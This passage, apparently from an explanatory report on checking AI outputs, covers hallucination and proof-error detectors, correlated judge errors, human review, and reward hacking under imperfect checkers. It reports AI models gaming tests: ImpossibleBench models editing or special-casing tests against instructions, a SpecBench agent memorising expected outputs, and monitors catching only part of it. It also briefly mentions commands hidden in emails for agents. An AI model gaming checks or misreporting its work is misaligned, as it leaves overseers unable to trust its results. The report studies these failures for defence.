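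### Finding unsupported statements

A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or that the available evidence doesn't support. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six sets of human-labelled examples to test hallucination detectors on 6,461 outputs from six tasks, including summarisation, translation and writing biographies. A detector has to mark the unsupported words. Its F1 score combines precision, the share of marked words that are unsupported, with recall, the share of unsupported words that it marks. A detector that finds half of the unsupported words and is right about half of the words it marks scores 0.5.

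The best of the seven methods tested scored 0.518. The best score rose to 0.691 when detectors only had to pick out the sentences that contained an unsupported statement.

The detector that scored 0.518 had been trained on RAGTruth, one of the six sets. It scored 0.865 on questions about a supplied text, where all the test examples came from RAGTruth, and 0.354 on biographies, where none did. Another detector trained on the same data, LettuceDetect, fell from 0.833 to 0.198. The scores of GPT-5-mini, which received only a written instruction, varied less, from 0.402 to 0.603. A company that chose a trained detector for its overall score could therefore get worse results if its own documents differed from the training data.

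The scores probably understate how often detectors notice that something is wrong. Two people can agree that a sentence contains a false claim and still mark different words in it, and some of the human labels are mistaken. About 31% of the examples are summaries written by systems older than today's chatbots. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of tests for hallucination detectors, warns against comparing scores across benchmarks because they define and count hallucinations differently.

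Detectors that compare an answer with a source also miss errors that the answer repeats from the source. If the document supplied to the model wrongly gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, the detector will treat an answer with that date as fully supported.

### Proposing errors and validating them

A mathematical solution can reach the right answer through a faulty argument, so comparing final answers isn't enough to check a proof. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tests detectors on solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad into which people inserted subtle faults, such as using a lemma without justification. The researchers therefore know where each fault is, but inserted faults may differ from the ones that models make. The Hard2Verify benchmark avoids this problem by using solutions that models wrote, in which expert mathematicians labelled each step.

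Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, used Hard2Verify and two other sets of problems to test a method called OSVerify. It separates the search for possible errors from the decision about whether they are real:

1. A model splits the solution into two parts and each part into two again.
2. A model looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in each part, always with the full problem and solution in view.
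3. A validator examines one proposed error at a time. It decides whether the error is real and, if so, whether it invalidates the solution. It repeats this 16 times for each proposed error.
4. OSVerify rejects the solution if, for any one proposed error, the share of votes saying that it invalidates the solution reaches a set threshold.

The method relies on errors being harder to find than to confirm, as Christiano pointed out about security holes in software. Nie and colleagues measured this asymmetry with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty item receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5. On research-level problems, the same model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged individual proposed errors. The gap is large, although the two tests involve different items.

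Asking a judge to vote many times on the whole solution doesn't have the same effect. If a judge rejects one wrong proof on 10% of readings and one correct proof on 15%, a thousand votes will give very accurate estimates of those rates but still rank the two proofs in the wrong order. In the experiments, the benefit of extra votes levelled off.

The table shows the share of wrong solutions that each method rejected when allowed to reject at most 5% of the correct ones. All figures are for gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model that the researchers chose so the problems would be hard for it.

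| Problems | 16 votes on the whole solution | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers set each threshold using the correct solutions in the test itself, while a user would have to choose it in advance. The choice matters a great deal, since on Putnam100 the untrained version could not reject any wrong solutions without also rejecting a correct one.

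OSVerify is meant to save experts time, and experts still check whatever it passes. Let p be the share of solutions that are correct, r the share of wrong ones rejected, and f the share of correct ones rejected. For each correct solution that reaches the experts, they have to read on average

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f))

solutions. If 1% of solutions are correct and f is 5%, the research-level figures in the table give about 68 solutions with voting and 45 with OSVerify. That is a third less reading, but 44 of the 45 solutions are still wrong.

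With stronger models, OSVerify has found mistakes in real research. Nie and colleagues ran it on 11 OpenAI preprints, and in each it found a mathematical mistake that OpenAI's own models had overlooked. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived correction. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes another case from his work on the project. Twelve rounds of review by models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in a number theory paper, but OSVerify then found one using the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers chose these examples themselves and don't report how many false alarms came with them, so the examples don't show how often the method succeeds.

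### Rejecting a wrong answer for the wrong reason

Suppose a solution contains a sign error on line 3 and arrives at 12, when the right answer is 14. A judge works through the problem, makes a different mistake and gets 15. It rejects the solution but wrongly places the error on line 7. A test that scores only verdicts counts this as a success.

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked models whether long solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming and other fields were flawed, and what the errors were. Another model then compared each reported error with the one experts had identified. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude Opus 4 were about equally good at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but GPT-4o was worse at identifying the error. The best model on that set identified the first error in 69.1% of the flawed solutions.

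In the hardest task, each argument contained the right verdict on a computer program but a wrong description of the program's flaw. The best model explained the argument's error in 40.1% of cases, and human experts did so in 26.4%. The experts often disagreed, so some of these cases may have had no clear answer. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

In the example, someone who trusts the judge will change line 7 and leave the sign error. The judge would also have rejected a correct solution, because the correct answer, 14, doesn't match the judge's 15 either. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes critics that similarly traced correct programs incorrectly and then used the faulty traces to object to them.

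When a judge reaches correct verdicts for the wrong reasons, a good test score is also a poor guide to future performance. A judge may have learned that long or awkward solutions are usually wrong, a rule that could work well on the test but fail on harder problems. In a debate, a judge who rejects a wrong answer because of an invented flaw rewards the debater who made up the flaw. Recchia and colleagues point out that accuracy figures alone wouldn't reveal this.

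Some newer tests give credit only when a method correctly identifies the error. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether judges notice that an answer relies on a document that has since been replaced. A judge that flags the document for a "content error" gets no credit, because it has noticed a problem without identifying it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) has a model compare each reported error with the errors expert referees found. The report has to identify the specific defect, such as a missing condition or a false statement.

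### What a second detector adds

A natural response to missed errors is to add another detector. If two detectors each miss 10% of faulty outputs and their misses are independent, together they miss

10% × 10% = 1%.

If the second detector misses half of what the first one misses, together they miss

10% × 50% = 5%.

Two detectors that each miss 10% of faulty outputs may together let through 10 of every 1,000 or 50 of every 1,000, depending on whether the second misses 10% or 50% of the faults that the first one missed. An operator can't find out which case applies by testing each detector separately, because the second detector's overall miss rate is 10% in both. Somebody has to run the second detector on the faults that the first one missed.

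A second detector also adds false alarms. Suppose each detector wrongly flags 5% of good outputs and the system rejects anything that either one flags. If the false alarms are independent, the system rejects 9.75% of good outputs. It rejects fewer if the detectors tend to flag the same good outputs.

Different language models' errors are unlikely to be independent. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) gave 32 models three sets of questions about what follows from, or best explains, a short text. On the hardest set, the models disagreed with the human answer 34% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, all 32 would be wrong together less than once in 10^14 questions. They were all wrong on 38 questions in that set, and on 8 and 4 in the other two. This doesn't prove that the models share a particular flaw, because unusually difficult questions could produce the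 same pattern. Either way, an operator can't rely on the models to correct each other on those questions. A majority vote did better than the best single model on only one of the three sets.

Choosing judge models from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* had found an extra bias towards models from a judge's own family. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a cheaper, faster kind of judge made mistakes in the same places, so passing cases from one to the other brought only small gains. A producer trained against a panel of such judges may also learn which errors they all miss.

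A second detector is more likely to help if it relies on different evidence. Elimelech and colleagues use a computer algebra program, which calculates independently of any language model. As a model reasons through a problem, the program picks out the equations the model writes and calculates both sides, substituting sample values for any variables. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, and the model keeps writing while it runs. If the two sides differ, the system deletes whatever came after the faulty line, adds a note giving the two values, and lets the model continue. It does this at most three times per problem.

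On 2,700 mathematics problems, these checks raised the accuracy of three small open models by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points, while the models wrote 6–7% more text. The largest gain was from 62.4% to 68.0%. The improvement came from answers in which the program had flagged an equation, and accuracy on the rest was essentially unchanged. The program can't detect when a model has misread the question, chosen a bad strategy or calculated correctly from a false premise. When the program can't evaluate an equation, it lets the model continue, so an answer with no flags may have contained nothing the program could check.

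### Human reviewers

People bring different evidence and experience to a review, but they have their own blind spots. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people looked for errors in models' reasoning about moral questions. They were worse at noticing omissions than contradictions or invented facts. When the model's verdict was wrong according to the benchmark, they also reported more errors in reasoning that contained none. Some may have taken their disagreement with the conclusion as proof of a mistake in the reasoning.

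People also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) cites research on this effect and argues that reviewers check less carefully when they seldom find anything. Reviewers can still miss fewer faults in total as AI improves. Suppose faults fall from 100 per 1,000 outputs to 10, and the reviewers' miss rate doubles from 20% to 40%. They now miss 4 faults per 1,000 outputs instead of 20. At these rates, the total number of missed faults would rise only if the number of outputs grew more than fivefold.

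Naito's main concern is that it will. He gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. AI helps applicants submit three times as many, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. If the agency used to approve 20 harmful applications out of 1,000, a rate of 2%, it now approves 30 out of 3,000, a rate of 1%. Each decision is more reliable, but harmful approvals have risen by half. To keep them at 20, the agency would have to cut its error rate to a third of what it was.

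This example leaves out the reviewers' time. If V applications arrive and each needs L hours of review, the agency needs V × L hours. An agency with 1,000 hours could spend an hour on each of the original applications, but only 20 minutes on each of the 3,000. The number of harmful applications that get through is

V × p × (1 − d),

where p is the share that are harmful and d is the share of those that reviewers catch. With 1,000 applications, p = 5% and d = 60%, reviewers catch 30 and miss 20. With 3,000 applications and p = 2.5%, the same d gives 45 caught and 30 missed, as in Naito's example. But if the shorter reviews reduce d to 40%, reviewers catch 30 and miss 45. The agency's records show the same number of catches as before, although harmful approvals have more than doubled.

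Naito hasn't fitted his theoretical model to data from any institution, but some evidence supports its assumptions. He cites a study which found that patent examiners with less time per application searched less, granted more patents and granted weaker ones on average. He also cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers that passed peer review at two major computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented.

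Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. If the workload grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the staff delays overload by 2.6 years. Naito would limit how much each person can submit, which restricts honest applicants too. Someone can also plant known errors among the cases to check whether reviewers' attention is slipping. This measures d directly, at least for the kinds of error planted.

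### Where detection is the better tool

Detection can find faults that nobody thought to rule out in advance, such as the mistakes OSVerify found in the 11 preprints. It can also find faults in a specification, as when AI reviewers caught mistakes in the formal statements that Browning and colleagues had written by hand.

Nobody can write a complete formal specification for much ordinary work, such as a good summary or a persuasive letter, but a reader can still notice that a summary leaves out the main finding. Readers can also find errors in mathematics that nobody has formalised. Liu reports that about half of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 were unverified at the time. Within days, three manuscripts had been withdrawn because of a sign error, and fourteen others had been revised.

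Detection also makes sense when a missed fault does little harm. In the earlier batch of 1,000 outputs, requiring certificates did less harm than using a detector only if accepting one faulty output was worse than losing about 67 good ones. A bad restaurant suggestion does much less harm than that. Someone drafting an email can ignore a false alarm and correct a real mistake in seconds, so even a mediocre detector saves effort. An agent about to delete a company's old records needs stronger evidence than a pass from its own checks.

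## What happens when an AI is trained or selected to pass the check?

If a company asks an AI for many answers and uses only those that pass a check, the share of wrong answers among them can be much higher than the checker's error rate on ordinary outputs suggests. Training the AI against the checker can make this worse, because the AI becomes more likely to write the kinds of answer that passed, including wrong ones.

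### Keeping only the answers that pass

Suppose an AI attempts a hard programming problem 10,000 times. Of the resulting programs, 100 are right and pass the tests, 100 are wrong but pass, and 9,800 are wrong and fail. The tests misclassify only 1% of the programs, but half of the 200 that pass are wrong.

This share depends on how hard the problem is. Let p be the share of attempts that are right and f the share of wrong attempts that pass. If every right attempt passes, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

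(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f).

In the example, p is 1% and f is about 1%. With the same f, if the AI got an easier problem right half the time, only about 1% of the accepted programs would be wrong. If it got a harder problem right once in a thousand attempts, about 91% would be wrong.

Making more attempts doesn't help. In the first example, one attempt in 50 passes, and the first one to pass is as likely to be wrong as right. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found that accepting wrong answers limits what repeated attempts can achieve, however much computing power is available. The limit disappears if f is zero, as it is for a proof checker that works correctly.

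### How training reinforces wrong answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and its verdict is the reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe a widely used version. The model writes several answers to the same question, the checker gives each one a 1 or a 0, and the training program calculates

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

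Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight programs. One is right, one is wrong but passes the check, and six fail. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two programs that passed each get an advantage of about 1.73, and the six that failed each get about −0.58, so the wrong program gets the same reinforcement as the right one. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its measured score without doing the intended task. The model doesn't have to intend to cheat, since training reinforces whatever passed.

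Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when wrong answers become a larger share of what passes. They assume that the checker stays the same and never rejects a right answer. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Let s_R, s_W and s_F be the gradients of the log-probabilities of right answers, wrong answers that pass, and answers that fail. Each gradient points in the direction that raises the probability of that kind of answer fastest. In their model of training, q grows exactly when

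(s_W − s_R) · (s_R − s_F) + q |s_W − s_R|² > 0.

The second term is never negative, and for given gradients it increases with q, so wrong answers that pass can speed up their own growth. The first term can be positive, but it is negative if learning to write right answers instead of failing ones also favours right answers over wrong ones that pass. If it is negative enough, q falls.

In the simplest case, the model has one adjustable number for each of the three kinds of answer, and the condition reduces to q > 1/2. The half-and-half mixture in the programming example would then stay at half, but if wrong answers started as a slight majority, their share would grow. Real models use the same parameters for all kinds of answer, so they have no such fixed threshold.

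### An experiment with a known true score

Outside a few fields, researchers rarely know the true quality of every answer a model writes during training, so they can't easily tell whether a rising reward means better work. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can calculate each answer's true quality exactly.

The task uses policies that allow or block an action by an AI agent. Each decision depends on up to ten facts, such as which tool the agent is trying to use and who is asking. The facts can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to find every smallest set of facts that settles a decision. The model must explain the decision by citing the facts behind it. The explanation's true score combines precision, the share of cited facts that matter, with recall, the extent to which the explanation covers one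 of those smallest sets. The explanation also loses marks if it is too long or gives the wrong decision.

For example, a policy might block an email because it contains confidential data and the recipient is outside the company. An explanation that cites those two facts gets full marks. One that cites all ten facts has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.2, for a combined score of about 0.33. A checker that tests only whether the cited facts are enough to settle the decision would give both explanations full marks.

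Arunkumar and colleagues made seven kinds of faulty checker, including this one, which they call the sufficiency proxy. Before training, they measured each checker's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each checker for 150 steps, while the exact program scored every explanation in the background. The model's true score started at 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two training runs.

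| Checker used as the reward | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only (is the decision right?) | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency proxy (are the cited facts enough?) | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only (no penalty for irrelevant facts) | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Random misreading of 5% of facts | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Random misreading of 15% of facts | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
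| Random misreading of 30% of facts | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Similar facts lumped together | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Out-of-date policy with one rule missing | 0.023 and 0.042 for two of the rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model as judge | 0.090, from a separate audit | 0.865 |

The sufficiency proxy gave the clearest case of reward hacking. In the first run, the proxy score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to cite more facts, on average 7.5 instead of 6.0 in one run and 8.6 instead of 5.1 in the other. Its explanations became slightly shorter, so a reviewer looking for unusually long answers would not have noticed the problem.

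The outcome-only checker failed in a different way. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so all the answers in a group usually got the same reward and none had an advantage. As a result, the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

Using a version of Claude Haiku as the judge did no measurable harm. Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected the model to exploit the judge, which at the start scored explanations too generously. But the judge ranked explanations fairly well, and the final true score was 0.865, close to the average of 0.871 with the exact checker. This single run with one judge shows that a model judge can be good enough for training, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

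For the same amount of ranking error reaching the model, checkers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. The model can learn a bad habit if an overgenerous checker rewards it, whereas an overly strict checker mostly withholds reward from good work.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, two models and various settings. In all ten runs, the sufficiency proxy produced a lower true score than exact training did, and in seven the difference was more than two standard errors. But the drop ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.218 in the original experiment, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the gap. They trained no model with more than 4 billion parameters because a larger one did not fit on their hardware. The direction of the effect is fairly well supported for small models on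 this task, but the results aren't enough to predict how much damage a faulty checker would do to a frontier model.

### Random mistakes and mistakes a model can repeat

Some researchers have concluded that an imperfect checker is good enough for training, while others have found that checker errors ruin the training. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and argue that most of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of error.

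Random errors are often tolerable. Let a be the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer and b the chance that it rejects a right one. A wrong answer earns a reward of a on average, and a right one earns 1 − b. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b.

If J is positive, right answers still get more reward on average than wrong ones, so training should still improve the model, only more slowly. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, it learns to be wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, reversing the reward on 40% of questions gave a J of 0.2 but lowered a Qwen model's final accuracy in mathematics only from 75.85% to 72.02%. The formula doesn't predict every result, since a Llama model in the same study collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although J was 0.4.

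An error the model can trigger reliably is more dangerous. In another study in the review, a checker for arithmetic problems accepted any answer that contained a certain word, even if the answer was wrong. The model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. A low error rate before training is therefore weak evidence that a checker will work during training if its errors follow a pattern the model can find and repeat.

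Arunkumar and colleagues' results for random misreading look worse than this account suggests, but their checker made more errors than the percentages imply. It had a 15% chance of misreading each of ten facts, so it misread at least one in about 80% of explanations.

A checker can also make the same mistake every time without the model learning to exploit it. Zhang registered an analysis plan, then trained small models on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP set. One group of runs used the original tests as the reward, about three per problem, and the other used a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. The original tests accepted many programs that failed the larger set, which inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. Yet on new problems, scored with the larger set, the models trained on the original tests were only 0.20 points behind. The registered analysis put an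 upper limit of 0.75 points on the average difference.

Zhang audited all 2,821 of the main model's apparently wrongly rewarded programs and confirmed mistakes in about 48%. But wrong acceptances didn't become more common during training, and the untrained model was already making the same mistakes. Each gap in the tests was specific to a particular problem, so the model probably had no general trick to learn. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were trained for a few hundred steps, so a more capable model, or one trained for longer, might still find one.

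The review's evidence is similarly limited, because 44 of its 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics.

### What training records cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that the record of a training run can't be enough to detect reward hacking if it contains only the questions, the answers, the checker's verdicts and the model's internal calculations.

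Suppose the checker accepted 200 answers. They could all be right, or 100 of them could be wrong. The checker gives the same verdicts in both cases, so training proceeds the same way and produces the same record. An alarm that uses only this record must go off equally often in both cases. For the same reason, the record can't be used to reliably identify which accepted answers are wrong, and no automatic correction based on it can guarantee fewer wrong answers without risking the loss of right ones. Methods that keep the model close to its starting point can't give this guarantee either.

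The proof treats every idea of correctness that fits the verdicts as possible. A person who reads the accepted answers usually knows more about the task than the verdicts reveal, and may see that a program doesn't do what the customer asked. That knowledge comes from outside the record, so the theorem doesn't rule out catching errors with human reviewers or AI monitors, but it does mean that their ability to catch them is limited by what they know about the task.

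Moya and colleagues add such knowledge through audits, which determine whether some of the accepted answers are right. They prove that a correction based on audits can make accepted errors less likely and right answers more likely, if it is strong enough to outweigh the pressure from the checker's rewards. In a test on a language model whose reward had been rising while its correctness fell, the correction reversed that trend.

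Frequent audits may be expensive. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that alternated a faulty checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker every ten steps reduced a lasting stall in learning to a delay. Preventing a collapse required using the perfect checker every two steps, and even then the model kept producing the feature that fooled the faulty one.

### Changing the task or watching for cheating

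One way to measure cheating is to give a model a task that it can't pass honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification. In some tasks one test required a wrong result, and in others two tests required different results for the same input. The models had instructions to put the specification before the tests, to leave the tests unchanged and to stop if they found a wrong test, so any model that passed had broken its instructions.

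GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks adapted from real software when one test was wrong, and 54% when the tests were contradictory. It passed only 2.9% of self-contained programming puzzles with one wrong test. Some models mostly changed the tests, while others also wrote code that treated the tests as special cases.

The experiment compared one attempt to detect cheating with several ways to prevent it. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks, which could be solved without cheating. Letting the models read the tests but not change them restored their performance on those tasks. Read-only access prevented only the cheating that relied on altering tests, so it worked best for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated that way.

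The wording of the instructions also affected how often the models cheated. On puzzles with contradictory tests, the strictest wording reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33% of them. The effect was smaller on real software, where looser wording raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%.

Another measure let the model stop and ask for a person's help. On real software with contradictory tests, this reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, with a fairly small loss on honest tasks. It made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1. Without this option, a model that found a faulty test had to keep working for a fixed number of turns, and after each failed submission it got another message that the tests had not passed.

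Zhong and colleagues tested detection by having Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 review records of successful cheating. The two models detected 86–89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42–65% on real software. In one case they missed, a model's code contradicted its instructions, and its output described the code as needed by older versions of the software.

If a monitor caught 65% of GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory tasks, it would miss cheating on about 19% of the tasks. That is about twice the 9% on which the model still cheated when it could ask for help. The comparison is rough because the monitors read records from several models. An operator could also use a monitor and let the model ask for help. All the models date from 2025, and the tasks were designed to be impossible, so the results don't measure how often current models cheat in ordinary work.

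### Passing the visible tests of a large program

Most programming tasks can be done honestly, but their tests may still reward a program that doesn't work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 30 large tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination, as a user would need them, without adding requirements. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test might do both in one query.

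Nearly every agent did very well on the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. Size explains only part of the variation (R² = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on programs over 25,000 lines.

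Selection can discard honest work. In one run, an agent building a compiler first wrote a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure, which kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, later replaced it with a program that had memorised the expected outputs. That version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, the features worked separately but failed when combined, which may mean only that the task was too hard for the agent. The term "reward hacking gap" therefore suggests more cheating than the study found. But a customer who trusts the visible tests still gets a faulty program, whether or not the agent cheated.

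Zhao and colleagues also found smaller gaps for more capable models, whereas Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more. The two results are compatible. A more capable model can build more of a large program properly, so it has less need for shortcuts, but it may also be better at getting around the tests when no honest solution exists.

Improving the visible tests had mixed results. When the agents could see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database but grew by 25 points for the compiler. The agents could learn from the extra tests what was missing, but this helped only if they could build it.

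Zhao and colleagues also cite later tests of deliberate exploits. In one, further training with reinforcement learning raised the share of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. In another, GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the reward hacking in a set of recorded runs.

### Faulty tests in widely used benchmarks

Zhong and colleagues planted contradictions between tests and instructions, but ordinary benchmarks already contain some. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one.

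They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems, or about 82, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is seriously faulty. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the repair that the instructions didn't mention. For example, one set of tests looked for a function with a specific name, so a working repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

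Faults like these favour a model that has seen the answer before. A model that remembers the expected function name can pass where an equally good programmer who has never seen it would fail. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included details from the software's release notes.

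Tests can also be too lenient. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which an automated attacker looked for repairs known to be incorrect that would still pass the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified problems sampled. A model in training may make many thousands of attempts, so it has plenty of chances to find such repairs.

OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An AI-assisted review found faults in 200 tasks, and human engineers found faults in 249. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was tests that let incomplete repairs pass, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

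The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%. At least 10 of the 80.3 points must therefore come from broken tasks, where passing is weak evidence that the repair was right.

Scores also depend on how an evaluator counts cheating. In June 2026, METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, gave GPT-5.6 Sol three different time horizons for this reason. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Suppose a model completes 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if the evaluator excludes the 20 tasks with cheating.

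### Testing the checker before training

Developers can look for faults in a checker before a model can exploit them. One method is fuzzing, which runs a program on many awkward inputs to find the ones it handles badly. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generates answers with known errors and gives them to both the checker intended for training and a stricter one. An engineer reviews any answer that only the training checker accepts and decides whether that checker needs repair.

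Ray tested checkers with deliberate bugs. On average, they accepted 83% of wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of wrong commands to software tools, and 56% of wrong programs. Stricter versions of the checkers accepted none of these wrong outputs. Ray then ran a simple search that repeatedly changed its answers to earn more reward. With the faulty arithmetic checker, the average reward reached 0.967, but only 15.4% of the answers were right by the stricter standard. With the strict checker, the average reward was 0.762, and 76.2% of the answers were right.

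Stricter checkers may reject good answers written in an unexpected form. Ray compared two existing mathematics checkers on 100 generated answers, 60 of them wrong and 40 right. The looser checker accepted 10 of the wrong answers, and the stricter one accepted none. The stricter checker could read only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for the looser one, although neither rejected any of the right answers.

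These experiments used small, artificial tasks and trained no language model. Fuzzing is itself a form of error detection, applied to the checker, so it may miss flaws that its generated answers don't trigger. There is some evidence that repairs work on more realistic tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which strengthening the programs that grade AI agents reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the agents' success rate.

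Other audits can show before training where trouble is likely. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts predicted which problems would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, the selection error, the direction of the checker's bias and a short trial run together indicated how training would go wrong. Both audits need a better standard to compare the checker with, which many tasks lack.

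### Generating the task and its checker together

Many of the faults in benchmarks arise because one person writes the instructions and someone else writes the tests. Rana and Ivanov (2026), in *Anchor*, generate both from a single specification. They apply the method to purchasing and manufacturing tasks in business software:

1. An expert describes the decisions, the rules and the goal, such as filling every order on time at the lowest cost.
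2. An engineer writes this description as a mathematical optimisation problem.
3. A solver finds a solution and proves that it is the best possible. If it can't, the system discards the task.
4. The system generates the written instructions, the starting records, a reference solution and the checker from the same specification.

The checker examines the final records in the business software and accepts any plan that follows all the rules and does as well as the proven optimum, even if it differs from the reference solution. For example, if two suppliers charge the same price and deliver equally fast, the AI can choose either. Many of the tests in SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, rejected good solutions because they differed from the reference solution.

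Experts spent about 40 hours creating 29 kinds of task, from which the system generated 300 individual tasks. On all 300, the reference solution received full marks and an agent that did nothing received zero. On τ-bench, an earlier benchmark, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. Rana and Ivanov also ran AI agents on their tasks 16,159 times and found no run that satisfied the checker's rules while beating the proven optimum. Such a run would have exposed an error in the specification or the checker.

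That test can't reveal every fault. Suppose the expert forgets to say that the company has banned a supplier. The instructions, the reference solution and the checker will all leave out the ban, so they will be consistent with one another, and the checker will accept an order from that supplier. This is the same problem as misformalisation in mathematics. If the banned supplier is also the cheapest, the proven optimum will include it, and no run will appear to do better than it should. Training against this checker would then teach the AI to buy from the banned supplier.

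## Can misuse be prevented by limiting what a system may output, rather than by filtering?

In misuse, someone wants a harmful output and looks for a way past the safeguards. This may be a user who asks for weapon instructions, for example, or an outsider who hides commands in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. Developers mostly rely on filters that block disallowed requests or answers. They can also restrict what the system is able to say or do, so that some harmful outputs can't occur.

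### Filters trained from a written policy

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers. They are based on a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what Claude may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Anthropic uses these rules to generate artificial examples of allowed and disallowed conversations, then trains a classifier, a model that sorts its input into categories, to tell them apart.

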